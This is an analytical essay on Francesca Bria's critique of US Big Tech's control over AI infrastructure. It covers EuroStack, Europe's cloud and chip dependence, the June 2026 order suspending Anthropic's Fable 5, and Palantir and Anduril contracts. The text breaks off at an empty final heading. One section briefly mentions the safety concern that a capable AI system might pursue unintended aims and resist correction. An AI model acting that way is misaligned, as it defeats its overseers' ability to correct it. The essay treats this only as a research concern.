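# Francesca Bria's critique of US Big Tech's power over AI

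## AI as infrastructure

Francesca Bria is an Italian innovation economist and digital policy adviser. She argues that a few companies, most of them American, own the chips, data centres, software and data that artificial intelligence (AI) runs on, and that a society that has to rent them loses some of its ability to govern itself. She wants Europe to build its own, partly under public control. Both her criticism and her proposal depend on treating AI as infrastructure, more like a railway or an electricity grid than an app.

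### From Barcelona to the EuroStack

Bria earned a doctorate in innovation economics at Imperial College London and worked for eight years at Nesta, a British innovation agency. In 2016 Ada Colau, then mayor of Barcelona, made her the city's chief technology officer. Colau and Bria rejected the model of the "smart city" that big technology companies were promoting. They rewrote the city's purchasing rules to favour open-source software, whose code anyone may read, change and reuse, and to keep the city in control of its data. They launched Decidim, an open-source platform where residents propose and debate measures. Bria also launched DECODE, an EU project on tools that let people decide who may use their data, and on putting such data to public use in city planning.

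In *Reclaiming Europe's Digital Sovereignty*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Bria writes that 70% of Barcelona's decisions came from citizen deliberation on the participation platform Decidim. She gives no source, no period and no definition of a decision. Taken literally, the figure is very unlikely to be right, because a large city makes thousands of decisions a year without such a platform, from building permits to staff appointments. It may be a loose statement of a narrower and quite plausible figure, such as the share of measures in one city plan that began as residents' proposals. That would still be a good result for Decidim, but it would not mean that citizens made most of the city's decisions. Without a source, the figure should not be used as evidence for public technology.

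From January 2020 to 2024, Bria was president of Italy's National Innovation Fund, a state-backed venture capital investor. She had seen a public buyer set terms in Barcelona, but at the fund she saw how little European technology there was to buy. Bria says successful start-ups turn to American investors and often move to Silicon Valley, while researchers leave for far higher pay at US companies. She is now an honorary professor at University College London's Institute for Innovation and Public Purpose and a senior fellow at the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, and she advises the European Commission.

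Bria developed her argument into its present form in a series of texts. A December 2023 blog post introduced the name EuroStack for a European-controlled set of digital technologies. In *European Digital Independence* (2024), a chapter in the AI Now Institute's volume *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy*, she called lithium, semiconductors, data and AI the modern equivalents of coal and steel, the industries with which European integration began. *EuroStack* (February 2025), by Bria, Timmers and Gernone, is the fullest statement of the argument and maps Europe's technological dependence layer by layer. *The Authoritarian Stack*, on US technology billionaires and the state, followed that year. The *Noema* essay defends the programme against a critic, and *Digital sovereignty and a new multilateralism for the AI era* (Bria, 2026) extends it to the United Nations and the Global South.

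### The layers beneath a chatbot

If a doctor in Lyon asks a chatbot to summarise a patient's file, she sees a product, but the work happens on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. The processing power it takes is called compute. Her hospital probably does not own those machines but rents them over the internet, an arrangement called the cloud. The provider is likely to be a hyperscaler, a company that rents out computing on a very large scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft or Google. If the chatbot runs on a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, the developer also needed vast amounts of compute to train it. Bria and colleagues put the cost of training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at an estimated $100 million.

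Contracts determine who may change or end a service, and the provider remains subject to its home country's law when it operates abroad. The US CLOUD Act, for example, covers data that American companies store in Europe.

Bria calls all the layers of AI, from minerals to models, the Stack. Her claim that it is infrastructure rests on how hard it is to leave. A user can easily replace an app, but a business that has built its applications with a cloud provider's tools would have to rebuild the core of those applications as well as move its data, as Bria and colleagues explain. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, similarly ties its chips to its own programming platform, CUDA, which gives developers who write for CUDA a reason to keep buying them.

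Bria uses "digital sovereignty" to mean a society's capacity to decide democratically how to build and govern this infrastructure. She distinguishes it from self-sufficiency, which the EuroStack report calls neither feasible nor desirable. *Unpacking Digital Sovereignty* (Kostis, Strich and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more broadly, applying it to firms and individuals as well as nations and including the practical ability to get out of a dependency that creates risks.

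### Who controls each layer

Bria and colleagues divide the Stack into seven layers, each building on the one below. The shares in the table come from the EuroStack report, and most are for 2024 or earlier.

| Layer | Who leads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials, energy and water | China | Over 90% of rare-earth refining |
| Chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Nvidia (US), ASML (Netherlands) | TSMC: about 90% of the most advanced chips. Nvidia: over 80% of AI chips. ASML: all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips |
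| Networks (masts, cables, satellites) | Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia in equipment; SpaceX in satellites | No overall share |
| Connected devices | Apple, Google, Samsung and Huawei for consumers; Bosch and Siemens in industry | No overall share |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 31%, 24% and 11% of the world market for rented computing infrastructure |
| Software | Microsoft, Google, Apple | Together over 90% of operating systems in Europe |
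| Data and AI | US, then China | 70% and 15% of foundation models developed since 2017 |

Control is concentrated at most layers, as Bria says, but who holds it varies by layer. American companies lead in cloud, software and AI models, while China leads in the bottom layer. Advanced chips depend on American design, Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines. Europe makes only about a tenth of the world's chips, but it holds about a quarter of the market for chipmaking equipment, and two of the three largest suppliers of telecoms equipment are European. A critique of US Big Tech therefore fits the top three layers well but the lower four only partly.

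One of Bria's two most repeated figures, from her *Noema* essay, is that just 4% of global cloud infrastructure is European-owned. She cites no source for it. The EuroStack report instead gives the market share of European providers, which it says fell from 26% in 2017 to 10%. If this is a share of the European market, the two figures can be compared. If European providers sold only in Europe, a 10% share there would equal 4% of the world market only if Europe accounted for 40% of all cloud spending. At a 16% share, the report's upper limit for 2021, Europe would need to account for 25%. The 4% figure is therefore the right order of magnitude, though the true share may be a little lower.

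Bria also states that Europeans "depend entirely" on Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the EuroStack report does not support this. It puts the three companies' combined share at almost 70%, in one place of the European cloud market and in another of the world market, and cites the same industry release both times. Either way, other companies, some of them also American, hold close to a third. In her 2026 brief, Bria gives no newer percentage and refers only to the "vast majority" of cloud infrastructure.

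The 70% figure for AI models comes from an old count, in a 2023 German feasibility study, of foundation models (large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks) built since 2017. The executive summary of the report by Bria and colleagues omits the starting year, and the publisher's web page changes the figure to 70% of models "used globally". A count of models does not measure use, because it gives an abandoned research model the same weight as one with hundreds of millions of users. The *Noema* essay goes further and places nearly all foundation models under Silicon Valley's control, one paragraph after praising DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. As of December 2026, the strongest models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while the best open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The old count therefore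 understates the American lead at the frontier and does not show China's lead in open models.

Looking at AI as infrastructure also draws attention to resources and labour that users never see. Data centres use 2–4% of the world's electricity, according to International Energy Agency figures in the EuroStack report, and over 20% of Ireland's. In 2023, Google's largest centres used an average of 2.1 million litres of water a day for cooling. Bria points to the poorly paid Kenyans who label content for ChatGPT, the Filipino moderators traumatised by what they have to watch, and the Congolese children who mine cobalt. These charges are serious, but they have little to do with who owns the data centre, since a European one also needs cobalt and cooling. Bria accepts this in the 2026 brief by calling for water assessments and real engagement with local communities before mining for Europe's own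 digital projects goes ahead.

### Does the builder govern?

The *Noema* essay ends with a political argument based on this map: "Whoever builds it, owns it. Whoever owns it, governs it." If both claims are true, a society that does not build its digital infrastructure cannot govern it, and regulation will never be enough.

The EuroStack report calls the cloud the "power grid" of the digital economy. When a private company owns a power grid under public regulation, contractors put up the pylons, but the company that pays them owns the result and can later sell it. AI can also have different builders and owners. DeepMind grew up in London, but it belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet.

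The second step, that owners of infrastructure govern, is more plausible but does not hold in general. A regulator can cap a grid company's prices, require it to connect customers and fine it for blackouts. The owner keeps the power to decide whatever the rules leave open, which economists call residual control. That can be a great deal of power, but it is less than governing. Bria's own position depends on this difference, because there would be nothing to enforce if owners simply governed. She insists that European regulation is not the problem and blames weak enforcement and the lack of industrial policy.

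The grid regulator, however, supervises a company whose managers and control room are inside the country, an advantage that a European cloud regulator lacks. An American hyperscaler may have a data centre in Frankfurt, but its parent company also answers to the US government. The second step of Bria's argument is much more convincing as the claim that an owner beyond a state's reach decides any matter on which that state cannot enforce its rules. European ownership would not fully solve this problem. ASML is Dutch and has no competitor in its most advanced machines, but US export controls still limit where it can sell them.

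The developer of an open-weight model may keep the copyright, but a hospital that has downloaded the parameters can run the model on its own computers, adapt it, and keep patients' files in the building. The developer cannot switch that copy off. However, the developer chose the training data and the model's built-in behaviour, and it will decide whether a successor is open too. The hospital also needs chips, and if it rents them from Amazon, it still depends on a US company. Bria concedes that the models of Mistral, the French developer of open-weight models, rely on Nvidia chips and US cloud infrastructure.

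Bria's inference is therefore weakest for things that cost almost nothing to copy and strongest for things that cost billions, such as chip factories and data centres. A policy based on it should spend its money on these expensive things. The policy also needs people to use what it builds. Kostis and colleagues point out in a conceptual paper that a government may pay for a sovereign cloud while its civil servants keep using US-hosted services out of habit. Bria makes a similar point about European firms that default to ChatGPT.

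### Control of AI and loss of control

Bria is concerned with who controls AI. Much AI safety research is about whether anyone will be able to control it, since a very capable system might pursue aims its developers never intended and resist correction. Either problem can arise without the other. A model that obeyed its owner perfectly would not resolve Bria's complaint, and could make the problem worse if the owner's purposes were bad. A public model trained on a European supercomputer under democratic supervision could still behave in ways its supervisors failed to foresee.

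She says little about this second problem. The 2026 brief calls for forums such as the G20 and the OECD to align "AI safety regimes", and it lists safety evaluations among the subjects for global norms, along with transparency, privacy and compute accountability. It does not specify which dangers the evaluations should test for, who should run them, or what should happen when a model fails. The *Noema* essay puts the word "safe" in quotation marks in its passage on the moderators whose work makes AI look safe.

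The omission matters most for open models, which the EuroStack report favours where feasible. On Bria's argument, they are attractive because no distant company can take them away. That same feature troubles anyone worried about dangerous capabilities, because nobody can recall a published model if a serious fault turns up later.

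## Dependence on US firms and the US government

Bria's geopolitical argument is about what the US government could do with American companies' position in the Stack. She never sets it out step by step, but it has four premises:

1. Europe runs on American cloud services and AI.
2. US law lets the government in Washington direct the companies that supply them.
3. That government is willing to use this power.
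4. Europe could not replace the services quickly.

In the *Noema* essay, Bria concludes that one executive order could cut access to the systems that run Europe's industries, hospitals and elections. She calls this a "sovereignty deficit", as opposed to a trade deficit. The distinction is useful because imported washing machines keep working if the exporter stops selling them, whereas a hospital that rents its computing over the internet can lose it the same day.

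The hyperscalers' market shares support the first premise. Another figure Bria often repeats, that Europe imports 80% of its digital technology, supports it less directly. She gave it again in May 2026 in an interview with the Portuguese news agency Lusa, *Europe only continent capable of saving democratic order* (2026). The figure has official sources. In her 2024 chapter for the AI Now Institute, she took it from a European Commission report, and the Italian think tank IAI cites a European Parliament resolution of January 2026 that puts the share at over 80%. But it covers all imports from outside the EU, including Taiwanese chips as well as American cloud contracts. According to Blancato's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), the imports come "mainly" from the US. The figure shows that Europe buys most of its digital technology abroad, but not how much of it the US government could switch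 off.

### Three kinds of leverage

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman coined the term "weaponised interdependence" in 2019 for a state's use of its control over key points in a shared network to coerce or watch those who depend on it. MicroMega's *Sovranità tecnologica* credits them with the idea and explains that networks of finance and information tend to gather around a few hubs. Whoever controls a hub can monitor other users or shut them out. One of Farrell and Newman's main examples is SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Although SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative, American officials obtained its records after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Iranian banks lost access to it in 2012 under US and European pressure.

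In her 2026 brief, Bria applies the term to cutting a country off from services and to extracting its data. She also describes American retaliation against European regulators. These three kinds of leverage rest on different laws, and a defence against one may do nothing against another.

The US government can cut off a service through export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners, or through sanctions, which forbid them to deal with listed people and organisations. Bria's best evidence is about chips. The US government has limited what Nvidia may sell to China and, through the Dutch government, what ASML may sell there. Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give it 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for permission to sell them. A government that can get such terms from one of the world's most valuable companies can probably get a cloud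 provider to close an account.

Her newer examples are weaker. Pax Silica is a US initiative of December 2025 to organise the supply of minerals, chips and data centres among allies. Bria lists Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands among its members and objects that the EU is only a "guest". The initiative may well be an attempt to deal with European countries one at a time, but it is not a threat to cut any of them off. Stargate, the $500 billion programme of AI data centres announced just after Donald Trump's second inauguration, is a venture of private companies led by OpenAI and SoftBank. It adds to the concentration of compute under American control, which supports the first and last premises, but it is not evidence of coercion.

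Bria also objects to the repeal in May 2025 of the AI Diffusion Framework, a US rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to most countries. She describes the repeal as a move from regulation to "cartel logic", meaning waivers and bilateral deals. The repeal also spared several EU members from the cap. But her concern about discretion is reasonable, because under a published cap a buyer knows its limit and doesn't depend on a deal that the other side can end when it wants.

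Bria's argument about access to data relies on the CLOUD Act, which obliges a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the data are stored, when investigators present a warrant or another valid legal order. Her phrase "extraterritorial surveillance requirements" makes the law sound broader, like constant monitoring of European servers. Still, a European customer has to trust American courts to refuse a bad request. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent, though he added that this had never happened. Melious' *The Fable 5 shutdown and who holds the off-switch*, a blog post by an AI vendor, cites this testimony and distinguishes the risk of a provider being forced to hand over data from the risk of it being forced to switch off a service, a distinction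 Bria tends to blur. The CLOUD Act creates only the first risk. A customer can reduce it by encrypting files and keeping the keys, but this works poorly for AI, since a model normally needs the unencrypted text to summarise it.

The third kind of leverage, punishing regulation, is the one Washington has used most openly against Europe. Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs on countries that regulate US technology firms. In December 2025 the US barred entry to Thierry Breton, the former EU commissioner behind the Digital Services Act (the EU's law on online platforms), and to leaders of the campaign groups HateAid and the Global Disinformation Index. Bria takes the message to be "regulate American technology platforms, and face retaliation".

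However, this kind of pressure does not depend on the Stack. A tariff works because Europe sells cars and medicines to Americans, and it would work just as well if every European hospital ran on a European cloud. Bria would presumably reply that dependence makes it harder to retaliate. She told Lusa that any trade dispute could turn into blackmail, because hospitals, schools and power grids need American technology. She also argues that the EU's trade deal with the US, which includes an estimated $40 billion of Nvidia chips and up to $750 billion of energy purchases, gives up autonomy in return for tariff relief. She claims in *Noema* that Europe cannot set its own rules without punishment, but it has not stopped enforcing them. The Commission fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million under the Digital Services Act in early December 2025, less than three weeks before the visa bans.

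### The prosecutor's email account

Bria uses the case of the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague to show that a cut-off can happen. Her 2026 brief states that Microsoft blocked the prosecutor's email account after US sanctions, and that a foreign company can therefore sever access to critical services "at Washington's behest".

The US sanctioned the prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025, after the court issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Khan had lost his Microsoft email and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though Microsoft acknowledged the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official and said it had been in contact with the court throughout.

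Both sides' accounts agree that Khan lost his account and that the court as a whole kept its services. They don't establish whether Microsoft or the court disconnected him, and Bria assumes an answer without evidence when she writes "blocked". Her argument doesn't depend heavily on the answer, because American companies may not provide services to a person on the sanctions list, so US law was the cause in either case. Nicolas Guillou, a sanctioned ICC judge, also lost access to American digital services, according to MicroMega.

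Sanctions of this type target named individuals. They show that the legal mechanism works and that being in Europe offers no protection from it, but they are poor evidence that Washington would shut off a country's public services, including hospitals and elections, which would do enormous damage to the American companies involved.

Bria says the affair led Denmark to phase out Microsoft in government, and she cites this as proof that leaving is feasible. The plan concerned office software at the country's digital ministry. That is a reasonable place to start because word processors have had free substitutes for decades, but it is little evidence that a government could replace a hyperscaler.

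### The order of June 2026

A month after Bria's warning to Lusa, the US government did cut off Europe's access to an important digital service. Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the government ordered the company to suspend access by any foreign national to Fable 5 and its other top model, Mythos 5. The order also covered foreign nationals in the US, including Anthropic's employees. Nachez, in *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5*, calls it the first known use of export controls on a large language model.

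Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Europe frets over American AI as the tech world descends on France* that Anthropic could not practically sort users by nationality on a shared cloud, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. The US government reopened access by letter on 30 June, eighteen days after the order, according to Piselli (2026) in *La saga di Mythos e Fable, ultimo atto*, and the models were back on 1 July. In the meantime, the EU had to negotiate with the White House instead of with its supplier. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those without access, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026).

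The practical damage was small. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) pointed out at the time that hardly any European company could have built its business on Fable 5, which was three days old. Customers could go back to Anthropic's older models.

People disagreed about what the order meant. *Dependence Day?*, by the French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government on AI, calls it the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. Nolan (2026) uses the same term in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Christakis rejects that description in *The Anthropic episode*, arguing that the order may have answered a real cybersecurity concern or may have been a mistake, but was not a deliberate move against Europe. *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, a post Grimm wrote with a colleague, goes further, saying that the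 administration apparently wanted the model shut down for everybody and that export controls were the easiest tool. Willison (2026) points to an Axios report that blamed personality clashes between Anthropic and the administration.

The order settles the second premise of Bria's argument, because it shows that the US government can make an American AI company withdraw its best product worldwide within a day. It supports the third premise only in part. The administration was willing to let a decision about something else harm allies, but there is no sign that it was trying to extract a concession from them. The motive makes no difference to a hospital that has lost its software, but it should matter to a government choosing a remedy. A government can negotiate notice periods and exemptions for allies to guard against careless or clumsy orders, but it needs a supplier beyond Washington's reach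 to guard against deliberate coercion.

Americans also lost access to the models, which weakens the argument that domestic ownership brings security. Domestic ownership protects users from foreign governments but not from their own.

Bria does not appear to have commented publicly on the order in English, Italian or Spanish. Others drew conclusions much like hers. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote in the Euronews opinion piece *America can switch off the world's AI* (2026) that Europe was becoming "a digital colony between two AI empires". In *Le facili sirene della sovranità tecnologica* (2026), the Italian economist Stefano da Empoli accepted that the shock was understandable but warned against the "easy sirens" of technological sovereignty.

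### Is the dependence worth worrying about?

Grimm thinks Europe has lived with this dependence for twenty years and done rather well from it. Google made a lot of money, and Europeans got Maps, Gmail and Search. AI may matter more to the economy, but Grimm sees the same kind of dependence.

Bria could accept the comparison, because she thinks the older dependence was bad as well. For example, she writes in *Noema* that European governments had to follow digital protocols dictated by US firms during the pandemic. She presumably means the contact-tracing apps of 2020, which ran properly on most phones only if they used a system designed by Apple and Google. Germany dropped its plan for a central database and adopted that system. France refused, and its app worked badly on iPhones. So governments did not strictly have to follow the companies, and many privacy researchers preferred the companies'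 design anyway. It is still odd that two phone makers settled a question of public health policy on which elected governments disagreed.

The better answer to Grimm is that past US governments' good record is reassuring only if future ones behave similarly. Although nobody in Washington switched off Gmail, somebody there did switch off Fable.

Grimm's historical objection is harder to answer. Poor countries have caught up by importing foreign technology. The post cites Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea as successes, and contrasts them with Mexico, Argentina and Brazil, which lost decades trying to replace imports with their own products. Bria replies to such arguments that spreading AI without controlling it is "nothing more than the efficient distribution of dependency", but this does not address the history. She would have a better answer if she looked more closely at the successes. Taiwan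 and South Korea imported technology and also spent public money on building their own companies. TSMC, for example, began in 1987 with Taiwanese government capital and technology from the Dutch company Philips. The record is therefore evidence against refusing imports, which Bria says she does not want to do, but much weaker evidence against developing domestic products alongside them.

Building a rival to American AI is very expensive. Grimm notes that Meta will spend $125 billion on chips this year, more than Germany spends on defence, and is still failing to catch up with the leading AI companies. This strongly supports Bria's premise that Europe could not replace American AI quickly. It is also a problem for her remedy, the EuroStack, because it faces the same obstacles and Europe would remain exposed during the years it took to build.

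DeepSeek seems to offer a way around the expense. In January 2025 the company published R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, and Nvidia lost $593 billion of market value in a single day. Bria gives R1's reported training cost as under $6 million. That figure covers only the final training run of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on, and leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the Nvidia chips. Still, she is right that good engineering can partly make up for scarce hardware.

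This also weakens her fourth premise. A European company that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday could have downloaded a Chinese open-weight model over the weekend. Whether that model would be good enough depends on the job. After using Fable, Grimm found even Opus 4.8, Anthropic's earlier model, "painful to use", and argues that in competitive work a slightly better model can bring much larger rewards. That is plausible for a trading firm, or for a security agency trying to find flaws before attackers do, but much less so for the doctor in Lyon who wants a summary of a patient's file. For ordinary uses like hers, open models greatly weaken a threat to withdraw a particular model, but not a threat to withdraw rented computing.

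Europe has some leverage as a customer, but not enough to rule out a cut-off. Grimm argues that heavy use of American models makes one less likely, because US companies would lobby to keep their customers, as Nvidia does over China. But Washington restricted chip sales to China for years despite the size of that market. Nvidia's lobbying won back some of the sales, but the company had to give up a share of the revenue.

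ASML's monopoly seems to give the EU more leverage, but a ban on sales and servicing would affect chip factories only gradually, because they already own the machines they use. Fable 5, by contrast, became unavailable on the day of the order. TSMC, in Taiwan, would probably be the first company to suffer. The US government could also retaliate in San Diego, where ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines. Grimm doubts that the EU would stay united in such a confrontation, because its eastern members rely on American troops to deter Russia. Nor could the EU decide alone, since the Dutch government issues ASML's export licences, and Bria lists the Netherlands as a member of Pax Silica.

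## The "Authoritarian Stack" and the risk to democracy

In her argument about dependence, Bria treats American technology companies as tools that the US government can use against Europe. In *The Authoritarian Stack*, she almost reverses the relationship and argues that a small group of investors and founders is taking over the government. She describes a "vertically integrated system of privatized control" that runs from cloud platforms and AI models to drones, military satellites and money. She puts four men at its head. Peter Thiel is an investor who co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and businesses. Elon Musk runs SpaceX, which owns the Starlink satellite network. Marc Andreessen and David Sacks are venture capitalists, and Sacks became Donald Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.

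Both accounts could be true if the companies and the state have merged, and Bria writes of a "structural merger". But who is in charge still matters for Europe, because its exposure depends on who wins the next US election if Washington commands the companies, while an election may change little if the companies are in command.

Bria argues that private firms are capturing the state, meaning they are gaining control over decisions that belong to elected governments. She also argues that the people behind these firms share the aim of replacing democracy. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the other, since a company could capture a ministry purely for the money, and a billionaire could despise elections without having any influence over the state.

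### The cycle

*The Authoritarian Stack 2* (2025), an Engage! blog post that reproduces parts of the project's website, describes the cycle behind the capture claim. Investors who think government is obsolete put money into companies that promise to do its work. The money buys influence through campaign donations and employees who move into government jobs. That influence brings contracts, and the contractors build systems that agencies come to rely on. Once an agency has trained its staff on a system and stored its data there, it can hardly stop using it. The payments continue, and the investors spend part of their returns on promoting their ideology.

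Thiel seems to fit Bria's account. He spent $15 million on J.D. Vance's 2022 Senate campaign, and Vance is now vice-president. Former executives of Palantir and of Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons that Thiel's fund backs, hold important posts in the Army and the White House. But Palantir's rise began long before this. It was selling software to US intelligence agencies by 2010, and it got into a major Army programme by suing. In 2016 a federal court ruled that the Army had broken the law by failing to consider commercial products such as Palantir's, and the company won the work in 2019.

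The cycle would continue without the ideology. A company with no opinion about democracy would still lobby, hire former officials and make its product hard to replace, as arms manufacturers have done for decades. Bria replies that the new group is faster, more international and more "ideologically coherent" than the old military-industrial complex. The claim of coherence needs separate evidence, because the cycle doesn't provide any.

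### The map

FES Future of Work's *The Authoritarian Stack* (2025) announced the project on 3 November. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German foundation close to the Social Democrats, funded it with support from the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, which is close to the Left party. Civic Tech Field Guide's *The Authoritarian Stack* credits Bria and José Bautista with the research and the Autonomy Institute with the data analysis. The team mapped 245 actors ("over 250" in other descriptions), thousands of connections and $45 billion in financial flows.

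The team tagged each actor and link with one or more of five layers: doctrine, regulation, capital, infrastructure, and key sectors such as defence and energy. The website also sorts the state functions at risk into data, defence, space, energy and money. According to Bria, the team worked from public documents and original research, and provides evidence for the links. She does not explain in her article how the team decided who belonged on the map, or what counts as an "ideological alliance". These criteria matter because a search that starts from Thiel and follows his investments will find a dense network around him. To show that the network is unusual, the team would need to map an older contractor, or the donors to the other party, in the same way.

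A journalist can use such a map to check who invested in what, or which official used to work for which supplier, but the map doesn't show how much influence each link carries. Thiel's $15 million appears as a line between his name and Vance's, with no indication of whether Vance would have lost without the money or has changed any position because of it.

The $45 billion is similarly hard to interpret because "flows" might include investments, donations and the ceilings of contracts. If it includes Palantir's best-known Army deal at face value, that deal makes up 22% of the total, and much of that money may never be spent. For comparison, Lockheed Martin sold about $50 billion of goods and services to the US government in 2024.

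### What the contracts hand over

Bria writes that in July 2025 the US Army "quietly signed" a $10 billion deal that handed Palantir control over battlefield intelligence, logistics, homeland security and immigration systems. The U.S. Army (2025) announced the deal in a press release the day it was awarded. The deal replaces 75 contracts with one and lets the Army and other Defense Department agencies buy Palantir's products at a discount for up to ten years. They may spend up to $10 billion but have not committed to spending any of it. Breaking Defense's *Army consolidates dozens of Palantir software contracts into one deal* (2025) quotes an Army official as saying the service can now buy software "a la carte". Bria is wrong to include homeland security and immigration systems, because the Army's announcement names no buyers outside the Defense Department.

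Spread over ten years, the ceiling comes to $1 billion a year, roughly half a percent of the Army's budget. That share probably understates the Army's dependence, because software can be cheap and still be hard to do without. Bria could have cited better evidence of the risk, such as an internal Army memo from September 2025, reported by Reuters. It warned that the Army could not see what users were doing on a prototype battlefield network from Anduril, Palantir and others, and could not verify that the software was secure. Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot, and Palantir denied that its own platform had any vulnerabilities.

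A later contract also fits her argument better. In March 2026 the U.S. Army gave Anduril a ten-year agreement worth up to $20 billion to replace more than 120 separate purchases (U.S. Army, 2026). The general in charge of defence against small drones said it provides "a foundational command and control capability". The Army promises competition on future programmes, but a competitor would have to fit into Anduril's system or persuade the Army to replace it.

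ImmigrationOS shows how such a position builds up. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave Palantir about $30 million in April 2025 to build this system, which helps officials choose whom to deport and follow each case through to removal. Bria writes that it would give "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements, but ICE used the phrase only for people leaving the country on their own. ICE skipped competitive bidding, arguing that only Palantir could deliver in time because it had worked on the agency's systems for over a decade. This is the lock-in that Bria describes, but the contract is much weaker evidence of capture, because an elected government wanted more deportations and bought a tool for them. The people targeted would be no better off if civil servants had written the same software.

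Detachment 201 is a smaller matter than Bria's account implies. In June 2025 the Army swore in four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in its reserve: the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta, OpenAI's product chief, and a former OpenAI research chief. They serve part-time as advisers, and the Army promised to keep them away from projects that could benefit their companies. The promise doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because a supplier benefits from helping a customer decide what it needs, even if someone else signs the contract.

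Bria's European cases vary in quality. She objects that the National Health Service (NHS) in England bought a £330 million data platform from Palantir "without meaningful public debate". But NHS England held a competitive tender, and doctors, campaigners and members of parliament argued about it for more than a year before the award in November 2023. A fairer objection is that Palantir entered the tender with experience no rival had, because it had worked on the NHS's Covid data store since 2020, first for £1 and then under a £23 million contract awarded without a competition.

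NHS England replies that it controls the data and that Palantir may process them only on its instructions. Palantir similarly describes itself as a software supplier that does not own, collect or sell its customers' data. These are good answers to the concern that Palantir will sell patients' records, but they don't address the risk that a hospital will become unable to manage its waiting lists without the software, even if it owns every record.

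*#rp26 speaker Francesca Bria* (re:publica, 2026) lists four German states whose police use Palantir: Bavaria, Hesse, North Rhine-Westphalia and Baden-Württemberg. Bria told Lusa that a society that does not control its digital infrastructure cannot protect its democracy. Yet Germany's Constitutional Court was able to restrict how police use Palantir's software without controlling its code. In February 2023 the court struck down the rules under which police in Hesse analysed data with the software, and the state had to write stricter ones.

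The Italian case is the weakest. Bria writes that Italy "quietly signed contracts" to integrate Starlink across military and emergency networks. The government negotiated with SpaceX over a deal for encrypted communications, reportedly worth €1.5 billion over five years, but the prime minister's office denied in January 2025 that it had signed anything. Two months later the defence minister said the talks had stalled. Bria may have smaller purchases or trials in mind, but she cites none.

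### Who is in charge?

It is hard to tell whether a company or a government is leading when they want the same thing, and easier when they disagree.

Musk ran Trump's cost-cutting office, the Department of Government Efficiency, until May 2025. He then fell out with the president, who threatened to cancel the government's contracts with Musk's companies. SpaceX kept its business even though Musk had lost his place in the government. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials reviewed the contracts and concluded that the government could not do without most of them.

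In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded that AI companies allow "all lawful use" of their models. *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use* (Ford, 2026) reported that Anthropic refused, although officials threatened to use a Cold War-era law to compel it. According to Scientific American, the company would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a national security threat, and OpenAI signed a contract hours later, according to *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond* (Goutbeek, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its agreement contained similar protections. Anthropic went to court, and Prospect reported that one appeals court had ruled for it and another against.

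Green European Journal's *Toppling the AI Empire* treats this as a win for the company, because the Pentagon had come to depend on a supplier that would not obey. That supports Bria's point about indispensable systems but undermines her picture of a single bloc. In June the government also made the same company switch off its two best models worldwide, so a company can evidently make itself hard to punish and still be punished by this administration.

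Scholars disagree about how much power technology companies have over the state. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of six essays, Maha Rafi Atal argues that technology billionaires want to become sovereigns themselves. Much of her evidence concerns land, including Musk's company town in Texas and a failed attempt to buy Greenland by Praxis, a start-up backed by Thiel and Andreessen. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler reply in the next essay that the state often conscripts the companies into its rivalry with China. Some, like Intel, volunteer in the hope of subsidies. Apple tried to stay neutral by moving production to India and Vietnam, and the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving it to the United States.

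In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, the legal scholar Cohen offers a way to combine these views. Businesses usually capture regulators to protect their profits, but Cohen argues that technology oligarchs also want to rebuild public administration and finance so that they can control them more easily. Although they talk about deregulation, they want a strong and wealthy state because their fortunes depend on it. Her account explains why Palantir's owners would both sell to the government and resent it. But a state strong enough to enrich them can also turn on them, as it did on Musk.

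None of this establishes how much damage technology billionaires have done to democracy. *Good-for-Nothing Entrepreneurs* (Naudé, 2025) finds a strong correlation between inequality, the rise of technology billionaires and democratic erosion in the West over the past quarter-century. Many other things changed in those years, including migration and how people get their news, so the correlation only modestly supports Bria's argument.

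### A shared aim?

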